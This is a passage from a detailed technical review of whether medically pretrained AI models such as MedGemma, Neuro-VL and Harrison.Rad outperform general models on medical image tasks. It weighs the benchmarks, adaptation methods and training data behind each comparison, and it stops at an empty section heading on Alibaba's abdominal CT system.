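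The gains on unseen questions were smaller. The article's abstract lists improvements of 2.6–10% in "medical image question answering", but those figures match the results for the text-only half of MedXpertQA, a set of difficult medical questions. On the half with images, MedGemma 4B led Gemma 3 4B by only 2.1 points (24.4% against 22.3%), and MedGemma 27B led Gemma 3 27B by 3.2 points. In text-only simulated consultations based on hospital records, MedGemma 27B reached the right diagnosis in 46.0% of cases and Gemma 3 27B in 35.2%.

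Medical training can make a model worse at other things, so Google also tested for this with general exams. The largest losses were on MMLU Pro, a hard multiple-choice test across academic subjects, where the 4B model fell from 43.6% to 39.1% and the text-only 27B model from 67.5% to 60.2%. Scores on a multilingual test stayed within about a point, and the 4B model lost 1.5 points on MMMU, which combines text and images. Sellergren and colleagues call these decreases minor. Most of them are, but the 27B model's seven-point loss on MMLU Pro could matter to a developer who needs general reasoning as well as medical knowledge.

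### Fine-tuning the pair on the same labels

A hospital that plans to fine-tune a model needs to know whether MedGemma will still lead afterwards. Sellergren and colleagues fine-tuned both 4B models with LoRA on three datasets that were not in MedGemma's training data. The tasks were detecting a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, classifying skin lesions, and classifying patches of bowel tissue. They fine-tuned the models for each task once with all the training images and once with a 10% sample that had equal numbers from each class.

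The models were scored by balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on each class. This prevents a model from scoring well by always giving the most common answer. Fine-tuning generally improved both models, and MedGemma generally stayed ahead. Its lead was most noticeable with 10% of the data.

On the collapsed lung task, Gemma 3 failed to learn and gave the majority answer for every image. With two classes, this gets all of one class right and all of the other wrong, for a balanced accuracy of 50%. Sellergren and colleagues think MedGemma avoided this failure at least partly because it had already trained on radiology images. But they used the same fixed learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) for every run, and a rate that suits one model may not suit another. Gemma 3 might have learned the task with different settings, and the researchers say that each use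 may need its own tuning.

The bowel tissue dataset contains 100,000 patches. The researchers set aside a tenth of them to choose the best version of each model, so "10% of the data" means 10% of the remaining 90,000, or about 9,000 labelled patches. The experiment supports starting from a medically pretrained model when labels are scarcer, but it does not show what happens on that task with only 50 or 500 labelled patches.

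The same dataset shows how much local labels can contribute. In an earlier experiment in the *MedGemma Technical Report*, MedGemma 4B as released had an F1 score of only 32.8 on these patches, even though tissue patches made up almost all of its medical image-text pairs. Full fine-tuning raised the score to 94.5. This shows that a medical model can need local training as much as a general one, but it does not measure the benefit of MedGemma's medical pretraining, because Google did not fine-tune Gemma 3 in that experiment.

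### Four comparisons in MedVLMBench

Zhong and colleagues tested whether the advantage holds across many pairs. Their benchmark, MedVLMBench, tests 18 models on 12 public dataset components, half for diagnosis and half for answering questions about images. They adapted contrastive models for diagnosis with linear probes, and generative models for question answering with LoRA while also training the projector.

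A simple average of the scores would mix up the effect of medical training with the difficulty of each dataset. The researchers therefore fitted a statistical model of this form:

$$\text{score}=\alpha+\beta G+u_{\text{dataset}}+u_{\text{family}}+u_{\text{model}}+\varepsilon$$

*G* is 1 for a general model and 0 for a medical one. The *u* terms account for differences between datasets, model families and individual models, and *ε* is the remaining random variation. β is then the average difference in score between general and medical models, so a negative value means the medical models did better. A value of 0.05 means the general models scored five percentage points higher.

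| Comparison | Task | β | 95% interval | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both off the shelf | Diagnosis | −0.04 | −0.11 to 0.03 | 0.256 |
| Both off the shelf | Questions | −0.07 | −0.12 to −0.01 | 0.013 |
| General adapted, medical off the shelf | Diagnosis | +0.18 | 0.05 to 0.31 | 0.005 |
| General adapted, medical off the shelf | Questions | +0.09 | 0.03 to 0.14 | 0.005 |
| Both adapted, unfamiliar image types | Diagnosis | +0.05 | −0.01 to 0.11 | 0.082 |
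| Both adapted, unfamiliar image types | Questions | +0.06 | 0.00 to 0.11 | 0.039 |
| Extra gain from multi-agent use (MDAgents) | Questions | −0.01 | −0.07 to 0.05 | 0.802 |
| Extra gain from multi-agent use (UCAgents) | Questions | −0.02 | −0.08 to 0.05 | 0.627 |

Before any adaptation, the medical models were slightly better at diagnosis, though the difference could be due to chance, and more clearly better at answering questions. LLaVA-Med did well on FairVLMed, a collection of laser scans of the retina, although its medical training did not include this type of image. After Zhong and colleagues adapted the general models but not the medical ones, the general models did better at both tasks.

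The last two rows cover systems in which several copies of a model discuss a case, with no further training. MDAgents gives the copies different expert roles and has them work in stages, while UCAgents is designed to keep the discussion tied to the image. In these rows, β measures whether general models benefited more than medical ones, and there was no sign that they did.

Most models gained little from the discussion. LLaVA-family models got worse because they invented findings or failed to follow the conversation. Zhong and colleagues suggest that hospitals should build agents on very large general models trained to reason. That may be good advice, but it is based on the failure of small models, with about four to eight billion parameters, and this part of the study did not test larger ones.

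### What a linear probe changed on CheXpert

Adaptation improved performance most on CheXpert. As released, the general contrastive models had an average AUROC of 50.4%, which is practically the same as guessing. Given 1,000 pairs of X-rays, each with one image that shows a particular finding and one that doesn't, they would score the image with the finding higher in about 504 pairs. Linear probing raised their average to 84.5%, or about 845 pairs.

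A linear probe can be written as

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

Here *x* is the encoder's embedding of an X-ray, and *p* is the estimated probability of a finding. Training adjusts only the weights *w* and the offset *b*, so the embedding must already have contained the information that raised the score to 84.5%.

The general encoders could therefore distinguish diseased from healthy lungs to a useful degree. As released, they failed because they couldn't match that difference to the right caption. A text encoder trained on web captions has probably been exposed to few examples of words such as "atelectasis", which means that part of a lung has collapsed. An off-the-shelf test of a contrastive model depends on how well it represents medical language as well as images, while a linear probe uses only the image features. This is why medical pretraining can matter a great deal before adaptation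 and much less afterwards.

However, CheXpert's training set has 223,414 labelled images, so it poorly represents a hospital with few labels. Zhong and colleagues recommend adaptation when "modest task-specific data or compute are available", but the CheXpert result does not show that a modest amount is enough. Even with so many labels, the general models only approached the best medical model. The medical side also had an advantage, because one of its models, MedCLIP, had used CheXpert in pretraining.

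PAPILA, a collection of retinal photographs for detecting glaucoma, has 364 training images. The adapted general models averaged 77.9% on it, compared with 75.9% for the best unadapted medical model. The test set has only 56 images, so the two-point difference is very weak evidence that the adapted general models are better.

### Do these comparisons test medical pretraining?

In the comparison with the largest effect, only the general model was fine-tuned on labeled data. This comparison is useful to a hospital choosing between a general model it can fine-tune and a medical product it can't. But a hospital with labeled data and access to MedGemma's weights can fine-tune MedGemma too. Zhong and colleagues point out that medical models are expensive to build, but a hospital that downloads one doesn't pay for its pretraining.

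It is fairer to compare the models after adapting both. In that comparison, the general models led by five points in diagnosis and six in question answering. The interval for diagnosis includes zero and the one for question answering barely excludes it, so the results are weak evidence that general models adapt better. They are much stronger evidence against medical models having a large advantage on these datasets.

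This comparison supports only a limited conclusion because it covers only image types outside the medical models' reported training. For example, it includes a chest X-ray model adapted to retinal photographs, where chest X-ray training is unlikely to help much. The average also includes several small, early medical models. PubMedCLIP was trained on about 80,000 images, and the pathology model PLIP was trained using captions from Twitter. A poor average for this group does not mean that medical pretraining as extensive as MedGemma's would fail.

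Sellergren and colleagues covered the missing case, in which both models are adapted and the medical one has already trained on the relevant type of image. The medical model kept its lead, particularly with fewer labels. This result is compatible with Zhong and colleagues' finding that labels can make up for missing medical pretraining. It shows that good pretraining on the right type of image reduces the number of labels needed.

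In MedVLMBench, a fine-tuned Gemma 3 and a MedGemma that had not been fine-tuned scored about the same on questions about images. In the LLaVA and Qwen families, the fine-tuned general model did better. Medical pretraining gave MedGemma roughly the same benefit that Gemma 3 got from fine-tuning on thousands of labelled questions, which is useful to a hospital that doesn't have that data.

### Encoders trained on ordinary photographs

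Some evidence comes from vision encoders alone. Meta's DINOv3 learned from 1.7 billion images without captions or medical training. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?*, left the encoder frozen and trained small add-on modules for a range of medical tasks. The table shows the best DINOv3 result for five of them:

| Task | Measure | DINOv3 | Comparison model |
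|---|---|---|---|
| 14 conditions on chest X-rays | AUROC | 78.7 | 77.7 (BiomedCLIP) |
| Pneumonia on chest X-rays | AUROC | 87.1 | 88.3 (BiomedCLIP) |
| 18 findings on chest CT | AUROC | 79.8 | 73.1 (CT-CLIP) |
| Cancer in lymph node tissue | AUROC | 84.0 | 96.5 (UNI) |
| Tumour outlines on PET/CT | Dice | 14.5 | 62.5 (VSmTrans) |

The Dice score measures how well the area marked by the software overlaps with the area marked by experts, and a perfect match scores 100. UNI is a medical encoder trained on tissue samples, and CT-CLIP is a medical model for CT scans.

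DINOv3 matched BiomedCLIP on X-rays and beat CT-CLIP on CT. The CT result is less impressive than it looks, partly because CT-CLIP's developers had only about 50,000 scans for pretraining. Liu and colleagues also describe training a classifier on DINOv3's embeddings but not on CT-CLIP's, so this may be another comparison in which only one model was given labels.

These failures may share a cause, which is that DINOv3 learned from everyday photographs, where an object's shape usually identifies it. X-rays and CT scans also show shapes, such as the outline of an enlarged heart. But pathologists look for changes in the texture and arrangement of cells, and PET scans show how actively tissue is using energy. DINOv3's features for PET images followed the anatomy instead of the active tumour. The model also did badly at tracing nerve cells in electron microscope images, where even its largest version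 had about three to five times the error of the best methods.

Not all of these failures are evidence for medical pretraining. In pathology, DINOv3 performed worse than medical encoders, including UNI, and no better than ResNet50, an old general network. For PET and electron microscopy, it performed worse than software trained specifically for the task. Those two tests included no medical foundation model, so one might have failed as well. Liu and colleagues also kept DINOv3 frozen throughout, and fine-tuning might have narrowed the gaps.

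A larger general encoder would not necessarily help. The largest of the three DINOv3 versions did best on the 14 chest conditions, but the middle-sized one did best on CT and the smallest on lymph node tissue. For the chest X-rays, accuracy rose with image resolution up to 512 × 512 pixels and then fell.

### Does medical training improve the image features?

Takeda and Sakai (2026), in *Does Medical Specialization of VLMs Enhance Discriminative Power?*, compared medical and general encoders on eight datasets. Using linear probes, they found no clear advantage for medical models and concluded that a better text encoder improves image features more than intensive training on medical images does.

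Their own scores give a more mixed picture when sorted into matched pairs. This table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the medical version gained or lost:

| Dataset | SigLIP to MedSigLIP | CLIP to BiomedCLIP | LLaVA to LLaVA-Med |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours, MRI | +2 | 0 | +1 |
| COVID-19, CT | +5 | +2 | +2 |
| Pneumonia, X-ray | +3 | +1 | 0 |
| Breast tumours, ultrasound | +4 | −4 | +4 |
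| Breast tumours, tissue | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Cervical cells | +5 | +1 | −2 |
| Diabetic eye disease | +13 | +4 | 0 |
| Skin cancer | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Average | +4.4 | +0.8 | +0.5 |

MedSigLIP improved on SigLIP in all eight tests. The biggest gain was in grading diabetic eye disease, for which MedSigLIP had a very large collection of labelled photographs. The smallest was in skin cancer, where general encoders already do well. MedSigLIP's size could account for part of the difference, but size alone would not explain why the gain is so much larger for retinal images.

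The other two pairs show almost no benefit from medical pretraining. This is expected for LLaVA-Med, because its medical training left the vision encoder unchanged. BiomedCLIP's training changed its encoder, but the images were figures from journal articles, and Takeda and Sakai suspect that the charts and diagrams among them weakened the result. The term "medical pretraining" covers very different amounts and kinds of training, and an average over all medical models hides these differences.

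The main evidence that the text encoder matters comes from LLM2CLIP, a general model that uses a large language model to process captions. It did better than most general models and beat a dermatology model, MONET, on skin cancer. But MedSigLIP matched or beat LLM2CLIP on all eight datasets. Since the models also differ in other ways, the study can't show that the text encoder caused the differences in performance.

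Takeda and Sakai's most useful finding for hospitals is that their breast ultrasound classifier relied on words printed on some of the images, such as "BREAST" or "AXILLA" (armpit). They showed this by hiding random parts of the images to see which ones affected the classifier's decision. Some images also have lines drawn across a tumour, and every encoder grouped the images partly by these words and lines.

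A classifier that relies on measurement lines can do well on the test without recognising a tumour, because someone has usually found the tumour before drawing the lines. It would then fail on an unmarked scan. The abstract describes general models as particularly vulnerable to this, but the detailed results show no important difference between general and medical models. Fine-tuning can make the problem worse because it reinforces reliance on any clue that predicts the label. A hospital should therefore remove or cover such marks before training either kind of model.

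### Tissue samples and retinal photographs

The case for medical pretraining is strongest in pathology, provided that the pretraining is extensive and specific to that field. UNI beat DINOv3 on lymph node tissue and also had the highest accuracy of any encoder on Takeda and Sakai's breast tissue dataset, at 91%, compared with 87% for MedSigLIP and LLM2CLIP. In Google's own tests, MedSigLIP averaged an AUROC of 87.8% on tissue tasks after linear probing, while the company's dedicated pathology encoder averaged 89.7%. Sellergren and colleagues acknowledge that the best pathology encoders still do better on several benchmarks. Google Research announced in *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5* that the later version can also process whole tissue slides, which the model in these comparisons could not.

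For retinal images, the answer has changed as general encoders have improved. *A foundation model for generalizable disease detection from retinal images* (2023) introduced RETFound, a model pretrained on retinal images. After fine-tuning, RETFound beat an encoder trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled everyday photographs, on most eye disease datasets. *Is an Ultra Large Natural Image-Based Foundation Model Superior to a Retina-Specific Model for Detecting Ocular and Systemic Diseases?* (2025) repeated RETFound's fine-tuning procedure with the general encoder DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3.

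This time the general encoder, DINOv2, was usually better than RETFound at detecting eye disease, and it needed fewer labels. The largest DINOv2 tested has 303 million parameters, the same as RETFound, so size does not explain the result. RETFound generally remained better at predicting diseases elsewhere in the body from retinal photographs, and needed fewer labels to do so. Signs of these diseases in the eye may be too subtle for an encoder trained on ordinary pictures, but the study does not establish the cause.

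These results complicate the rule that medical models do better when labels are scarce. They also show how quickly a claim that a medical model is better can go out of date. RETFound's original comparison with a general encoder of the time was fair, but a better general encoder later reversed part of the result.

Nouyed, Al-Mamun and Adjeroh (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of General-Purpose vs. Domain-Specific Multimodal Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, tested more recent models on a simpler task, telling retinas with diabetic disease from normal ones:

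| Model | Type | Use | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedSigLIP | Medical | Fine-tuned | 94.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | Off the shelf | 88.5 |
| MedGemma 1.5 | Medical | Off the shelf | 88.2 |
| EyeCLIP | Eye-specific | Fine-tuned | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | General | Off the shelf | 77.9 |
| RETFound | Eye-specific | Fine-tuned | 77.1 |
| Pixtral-Large | General | Off the shelf | 70.7 |

Gemini 3 Flash matched MedGemma 1.5 without any training on the task. The two eye-specific models, RETFound and EyeCLIP, did no better than Gemini despite being fine-tuned. MedSigLIP came first, but it had labels that the conversational models lacked, so its lead over Gemini can't be attributed to medical pretraining alone. Its lead over RETFound and EyeCLIP is more informative because all three received labels.

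The results also depended on how the models were adapted. Replacing fine-tuning with a linear probe raised RETFound's accuracy by 9.7 points and EyeCLIP's by 2.3, but lowered MedSigLIP's by 0.8. Full fine-tuning can damage good features if the training set is small or the settings are wrong. RETFound's gain is larger than most of the gaps between general and medical models in this section, so a comparison that uses only one adaptation method may reflect how well that method suits each model.

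Hospitals can also put labelled examples into a model's prompt, which requires no change to its weights. *In-Context Learning for Data-Efficient Diabetic Retinopathy Detection via Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025) tested this with the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. With 20 examples of each class, the model's accuracy rose from 64.1% to 77.3%, below RETFound's 84.9%. Its confidence was also less reliable: the probabilities it gave differed from its actual accuracy by an average of about 29 percentage points, compared with 8 for RETFound. The benefit of adding examples seems smaller for newer models. In the tests by Nouyed and colleagues, examples raised GPT-5.2's score by 3.6 points but lowered Gemini 3 Flash's by 3.4.

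### How many labelled images are enough?

Zhong and colleagues say that they cannot use their benchmark to estimate the number of labels at which a general model catches up with a medical one. They gave each model one fixed training set per task. Sellergren and colleagues used two training set sizes, which can show a trend but not where the difference disappears.

The older benchmark *Navigating Data Scarcity using Foundation Models* (2024) used much smaller training sets. BiomedCLIP did best on average with only a few examples, but much larger general CLIP models overtook it as the number grew. With 20 examples, two of the general models were slightly ahead, scoring 82.3 and 82.5 against BiomedCLIP's 81.9. Their size probably helped, so BiomedCLIP might keep its lead up to a larger number of examples against a general model of similar size.

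That crossover is far below the roughly 9,000 tissue patches at which MedGemma still had an advantage. The studies used different models, tasks and adaptation methods, so they don't establish a single threshold. A task that depends on a large, obvious shape may need few labels with either model. One that depends on fine texture or a rare sign may need many more, especially if the general encoder's features don't capture the relevant detail. A linear probe can't add that detail, however many labels it is trained on.

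A proper test would measure a learning curve for each model in a matched pair, one medical and one general. Researchers would adapt both models with 50, 200, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 labelled images, tuning the settings separately for each model at each size. They would repeat every run with different random samples, because a sample of 50 images can easily be unrepresentative. If the two curves met at 1,000 images, a hospital with 5,000 would have little reason to prefer the medical model for its accuracy.

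A hospital can run a small version of this comparison on its own images. Sellergren and colleagues advise developers to compare MedGemma with other base models on the task they care about. Linear probes make this practical because the hospital computes each embedding once and can then quickly train classifiers on subsets of different sizes. It also needs a separate test set that shares no patients with the training images and is large enough to detect the difference it cares about; PAPILA's 56 test images would be too few.

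## What data does a medical model need, and what do hospital archives add?

A medical model needs images of the kind it will read, from many different patients and ideally with radiologists' reports. Dataset size is a poor guide to whether a dataset meets these needs, because developers count different things. Hospital archives add complete examinations, reports and earlier scans of the same patients, little of which is on the web. The best evidence that archive data helps comes from brain imaging, where a model trained on one health system's archive clearly beat frontier models, although its developers ran the tests themselves.

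### What the dataset sizes count

Two of the models in the table below come from the University of Michigan and analyze CT and MRI scans of the head and neck. *Health system learning enables generalist neuroimaging models* (Kondepudi, Rao and colleagues, 2026) described NeuroVFM in *Nature Medicine* in July. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Zhao, Rao and colleagues, 2026) described its successor, Neuro-VL, in November.

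| Model | Type | Size of dataset | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | General | 10 billion | Web images with text |
| CLIP | General | 400 million | Web images with captions |
| MedGemma | Medical | About 32.5 million | Patches of tissue slides with captions |
| BiomedCLIP | Medical | 15.3 million | Figures from journal articles with captions |
| Harrison.Rad 1.5 | Medical | About 6.5 million | Studies |
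| NeuroVFM | Medical | 5.24 million | Three-dimensional scans |
| Neuro-VL | Medical | 911,506 | Studies |
| MedCLIP | Medical | 570,000 | Chest X-rays with text |

A study is one imaging examination. A brain MRI study usually contains several scans made with different settings, and each scan is a stack of slices. The full archive behind Neuro-VL, including the studies set aside for testing, holds 961,683 studies from 440,236 patients, with 9.7 million scans. The model takes in 48 slices per scan. Counting each slice as an image would give about 465 million images, more than CLIP's whole dataset, but they would still come from only about 440,000 people.

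MedGemma's tissue patches need the same caution. Software cuts a scanned slide into small squares, and one slide can yield thousands of them. Patches from one slide show the same patient's tissue with the same stain, so they add less information than the same number of patches from different patients. Statisticians estimate the effect of such overlap with this formula:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

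Here *n* is the total number of images, *m* is the number per patient, and *ρ* measures how alike one patient's images are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. In a hypothetical collection of 1,000 patients with 1,000 patches each, a *ρ* of 0.1 makes the million patches equivalent to about 9,900 independent ones. The formula applies to estimates of an average, so it is only a rough guide to what a neural network learns. But extra patches from the same patients cannot add examples of a disease that none of those patients has.

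The number of patients also matters for testing, because a model may score better on a person's later scans if it was trained on their earlier ones. Zhao and colleagues tested Neuro-VL on studies from July 2025 onwards and removed 25,817 earlier studies of the same patients from the training data. In the NeuroVFM test, about a third of the patients also had scans in the training set. Kondepudi and colleagues repeated the test without those patients, and the scores and rankings hardly changed.

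### Removing duplicates and adding reports

Deduplication removes copies and near-copies from a dataset. It saves computation, makes a model less likely to memorise individual examples, and keeps training images out of the test set. Neighbouring CT slices are obvious candidates for removal because they look almost the same. For MedGemma, Sellergren and colleagues selected CT and MRI slices that a radiologist's report had linked to a specific finding. They also cut a set of 500,000 artificial medical questions to 200,000 by sorting them by vocabulary into 100 groups and drawing equally from each.

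Deduplication can remove useful medical data. Two normal chest X-rays may look alike but come from different people, and two scans of one patient taken six months apart may differ only in the growth of a tumour. Developers sometimes repeat data on purpose. To give rare diseases more weight, Kondepudi and colleagues sampled studies with replacement when they trained NeuroVFM to write reports, so their 444,188 training examples contained only about 270,000 different studies.

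Training on scans paired with their reports teaches a model medical language without anyone labeling images by hand. But a brain scan report may describe a dozen findings, and matching the whole report to the whole scan can make it hard for the model to tell them apart. Neuro-VL's vision encoder therefore learned two equally weighted contrastive tasks: matching a study to a single sentence from a summary of its report, and matching it to the full summary.

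Training on reports also limits what a model learns, because radiologists write down only some of what a scan shows. NeuroVFM learned without reports. During training, most of each scan was hidden, and the model predicted the embedding of the hidden part from the visible part. Kondepudi and colleagues compared it with HLIP, a model they trained on reports from the same archive. To test how well each model's embeddings could be used to detect Alzheimer's disease, they trained a classifier on them using one public dataset and applied it to two others. NeuroVFM's AUROC was 93.5% and 88.1%, against 76.2% and 69.1% for HLIP. But HLIP did better on most tasks in CQ500, a small collection of head CTs labelled with findings that radiologists routinely report. Reports seem more useful for findings that radiologists name than for diseases they can't diagnose from the scan alone.

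### How Google mixed medical and general data

Medical data made up 2% of the training mixture for MedGemma's vision encoder, and the developers had to divide that share among very different kinds of image. They first weighted each dataset by its size. Tissue patches made up about 98% of the medical image-text pairs, so X-rays, CT, MRI, skin and retinal images together would have accounted for about four in every 10,000 training examples.

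Sellergren and colleagues then adjusted the weights by trial and error. After each training run, they checked how the encoder's scores had changed on validation images, which are kept out of training. Suppose a run included 100,000 retinal examples, but the retinal score peaked after 60,000 and then fell. The fall is a sign of overfitting, meaning the encoder had begun to learn details specific to the training images. The developers would cut the retinal weight so that the next run included about 60,000 retinal examples. If the score for skin images was still rising at the end, they would double the weight for skin. They repeated this until all the scores peaked together near the end of the run.

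The result depends on the tasks Google used for tuning, which covered chest X-rays, tissue patches, diabetic eye disease, skin conditions and, as a check on general ability, everyday photographs. A developer building a model to read ultrasound has little reason to expect the same balance to work.

For the language model, Google chose a medical data share of about 12% through tuning experiments and adjusted the dataset weights in a similar way. It trained the model for about five passes through the medical data. Google selected the final version by its validation scores on writing chest X-ray reports and answering questions about medical images. It added no medical text until post-training, because Gemma 3's original training text was already large and broad.

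General data filled the rest of both mixtures because neural networks tend to lose skills when training no longer covers them, and MedGemma still has to follow instructions and read ordinary text. The general data limited this loss, but MedGemma's scores on general exams still fell.

A 2% share can still mean a lot of medical training. At that share, training the encoder once on each of 33 million medical pairs would take 1.65 billion examples in total. A hospital could not easily repeat this training, even if it had the same images.

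### The argument for hospital archives

The best case for medical models is that reading scans is a visual skill and most of the material for learning it is inside hospitals. Jarrel Seah, a neuroradiologist and chief medical and AI officer of Harrison.ai, makes this argument in *Domain Beats Generalist Where It Counts*. He accepts that frontier models may outperform specialised tools on written questions, but argues that "reasoning cannot surface a finding it never saw in the image". A medical guideline, for example, only explains what to do about a lung nodule once somebody has found it.

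Hospitals store their scans in a picture archiving and communication system (PACS), where each study is linked to its report. The archive includes normal and poor-quality scans from many makes of scanner, whereas articles and teaching websites usually show a few slices chosen to illustrate a point. Publicly available head scans are especially scarce because they can reveal the patient's face. Kondepudi and colleagues give this scarcity as one reason frontier models are weak in brain imaging.

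Hospital archives also hold earlier scans of the same patient. Zhao and colleagues assembled about 155,000 pairs of current and earlier studies to teach Neuro-VL to describe changes over time. A developer who collects single images from the web would struggle to build such a set.

Seah expects the gap to last because general developers lack these records, along with the corrections, follow-up and laboratory results that show whether a report was right. The argument is plausible, but it comes from a company that sells radiology AI, so it needs support from tests in which models trained on archives do better.

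### The Michigan models against general models

NeuroVFM's developers first tested its vision encoder by itself. They trained the same kind of classifier on it and on several rival encoders, without changing the encoders, and measured how well each classifier detected 156 diagnoses in about 50,000 studies. NeuroVFM had an average AUROC of 92.7% on CT and 92.5% on MRI. DINOv3, which Meta trained on everyday photographs, was only 2.2 points behind. BiomedCLIP, which was trained on 15 million journal figures, was 2.9 points behind, so the journal figures did not prepare it for brain scans any better than everyday photographs prepared DINOv3.

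The small gap between NeuroVFM and DINOv3 is the best evidence in this study against the argument for training on hospital archives. The classifiers had labels from roughly 440,000 imaging studies, and with that many labels DINOv3, a general encoder, performed nearly as well as NeuroVFM. Hospitals with fewer labels have more to gain from NeuroVFM, which needed 32–56% fewer positive examples than the other encoders to reach the same performance on CT and 7–38% fewer on MRI.

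The size of the archive mattered too. When Kondepudi and colleagues pretrained NeuroVFM on only 5% of their data, its AUROC was 7 to 10 points lower, which would put it at about 83–86%, below DINOv3's roughly 90%. A hospital with fewer than 30,000 studies would probably do better to start from an existing model than to pretrain its own. NeuroVFM was still improving at the full archive size, so more data might have widened its lead.

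The gap was much larger when models had to report findings without a classifier trained for the task. The Michigan team connected NeuroVFM to a general language model, Qwen3-14B, and compared its reports with GPT-5's during one week of routine care in January 2026. Doctors did not use the results for treatment. Of 1,155 patients, 155 had a critical finding, such as a bleed that needed urgent attention. Decisions about urgency based on NeuroVFM's reports had a balanced accuracy of 92.6%, against 71.2% for GPT-5's. NeuroVFM still missed 21 of the 155 critical cases, which is too many for it to be used without a radiologist.

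The comparison was not entirely even. GPT-5 could not accept three-dimensional scans, so it received every other slice as a small two-dimensional image. In a separate test, raising the number of scans per study from five to 15 hardly improved its results, so the limit on scans probably doesn't explain the gap. The physicians who judged urgency were among the study's authors, but they did not know which model had written each report.

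Neuro-VL was trained on more data than its predecessor and has a smaller language model, with eight billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues compared it with GPT-5.4 and the general open-weight model Gemma 4 on 31,975 questions. They sorted the questions into 17 groups by dataset and task, such as locating or diagnosing an abnormality. Neuro-VL beat each general model in 16 of the 17, with an average lead of 15.9 points over GPT-5.4 and 16.9 over Gemma 4. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to diagnosis questions about scans from Michigan. Each question had six options, so guessing would score about 17%.

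| Model | Type | CT | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuro-VL | Medical, head and neck | 85 | 81 |
| GPT-5.4 | General | 61 | 58 |
| Gemma 4 | General | 60 | 52 |
| NeuroVFM | Medical, head and neck | 56 | 58 |
| Qwen3-VL | General | 52 | 39 |
| MedGemma 1.5 | Medical, broad | 34 | 35 |
| LLaVA-Med 1.5 | Medical, broad | 18 | 15 |

Medical models took both the top and bottom places. MedGemma 1.5 has four billion parameters and Gemma 4 has 31 billion, so size explains part of the difference between them. But even NeuroVFM, which learned from the same hospital's scans as Neuro-VL, did no better than GPT-5.4. NeuroVFM writes findings but does not answer questions, so GPT-5.4 had to answer from those findings, without anything NeuroVFM had left out. Developers therefore needed both an archive and a model trained to answer questions about it.

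General models from the GPT-5 family turned the radiologists' reports into 740,000 questions and answers to train Neuro-VL. Models from the same family also wrote the test questions for the four datasets that came with reports, including the Michigan scans. Neuro-VL was therefore trained on questions similar in style to these test questions, which may explain some of its lead. Style is unlikely to explain all of it, because Neuro-VL also led on most of the public datasets without reports, where the answers came from diagnoses and outlines of abnormalities already in the data.

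Neuro-VL correctly answered 87.5% of questions about changes on follow-up scans, compared with 81.6% for GPT-5.4. An AI judge preferred Neuro-VL's reports on these scans 1.4 times as often as GPT-5.4's, compared with 2.4 times for single studies. The judge agreed with experts slightly less than the experts agreed with one another. Earlier scans therefore gave Neuro-VL a useful skill, but its lead over GPT-5.4 was no larger on follow-up scans than on single studies.

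The largest differences appeared when the question contained a false assumption. The researchers asked about abnormalities, such as an abscess on the left, in 320 normal scans. GPT-5.4 avoided inventing a serious abnormality 87.7% of the time when the question was neutral, but only 51.4% when the question assumed an abnormality and its location. Neuro-VL stayed at 96–97%. When the question named the wrong diagnosis for a brain tumour or stroke, GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 99.6% to 44.5% and Neuro-VL's from 95.1% to 90.2%.

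This is a serious weakness in GPT-5.4, because doctors often send a patient for a scan with a suspected diagnosis. But the result reflects Neuro-VL's training exercises more than its archive. Its developers paired questions about one patient with another patient's scan and taught the model to correct the mismatch. The developer of a general model could use the same exercise with a much smaller set of scans and reports.

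### Harrison.Rad: the company's exam and outside tests

Harrison.ai offers similar evidence for X-rays. Its mock exam imitates the short cases in the FRCR. Each of the 16 papers had 25 abnormal X-rays and a maximum of 125 marks. The company set a pass mark for each paper, averaging 73.2. Mall and colleagues report these results:

| System | Median mark (out of 125) | Papers passed (out of 16) |
|---|---|---|
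| Harrison.Rad 1.5, agentic version | 86.5 | 10 |
| Harrison.Rad 1.5 | 73.5 | 8 |
| Harrison.Rad 1 | 71.0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 38.0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 23.0 | 0 |
| MedGemma 27B | 18.0 | 0 |

The headline comparison is between GPT-5.4, which scored 44, and a system that can consult several of Harrison.ai's models, which scored 86.5. Harrison.Rad 1.5 alone barely reached the average pass mark. The company also ran GPT-5.4 with its reasoning turned off and limited Claude's answers to 100 tokens (roughly 75 words), although the task was to describe findings. It tested Gemini 3 Flash, which is smaller and cheaper than Gemini 3 Pro. An AI judge marked the answers. Better settings might have raised the general models' marks, but GPT-5.4 would have needed about 30 more marks to pass.

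The gap was much smaller on multiple-choice questions. On 13,390 questions about diagnosis, Harrison.Rad 1.5 got 82.0% right, MedGemma 27B 79.3% and GPT-5.4 77.6%. The agentic version that did so well in the mock exam scored 78.0%. The mock exam is closer to a radiologist's work because it doesn't list possible answers, so its larger gap is probably more relevant to hospitals. But Seah acknowledges that the company has not released the exam and that Harrison.Rad 1.5 has not had outside scrutiny.

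Outside organisations have tested the earlier model, Harrison.Rad 1. In a 2026 study in the *American Journal of Roentgenology*, radiologists from Stanford, Mass General Brigham and Seoul National University Hospital compared reports by four AI systems on 212 chest X-rays. According to Seah, the radiologists accepted up to 75.5% of Harrison.Rad 1's reports, compared with 16–57% for the other systems. Mall and colleagues report that Harrison.Rad 1 invented findings in 5.7% of cases and Gemini 2.5 in 10.8%. Two other systems built for chest X-rays, MAIRA-2 and MedRAX, did so more often than Gemini, in 19.3% and 53.8% of cases, so the study supports Harrison.Rad 1 more than it supports medical models in general.

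The American College of Radiology and Mass General Brigham ran the other test, at the college's 2025 annual meeting. There, 113 participants rated reports on 117 cases without knowing who or what had written them. Across 2,840 ratings, they judged 65.4% of Harrison.Rad 1's reports acceptable, against 79.6% of radiologists' reports. This result does not show how the model compares with a frontier model. Although outside organisations ran both tests, the figures come from Harrison.ai's accounts.

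### Alibaba's abdominal CT system

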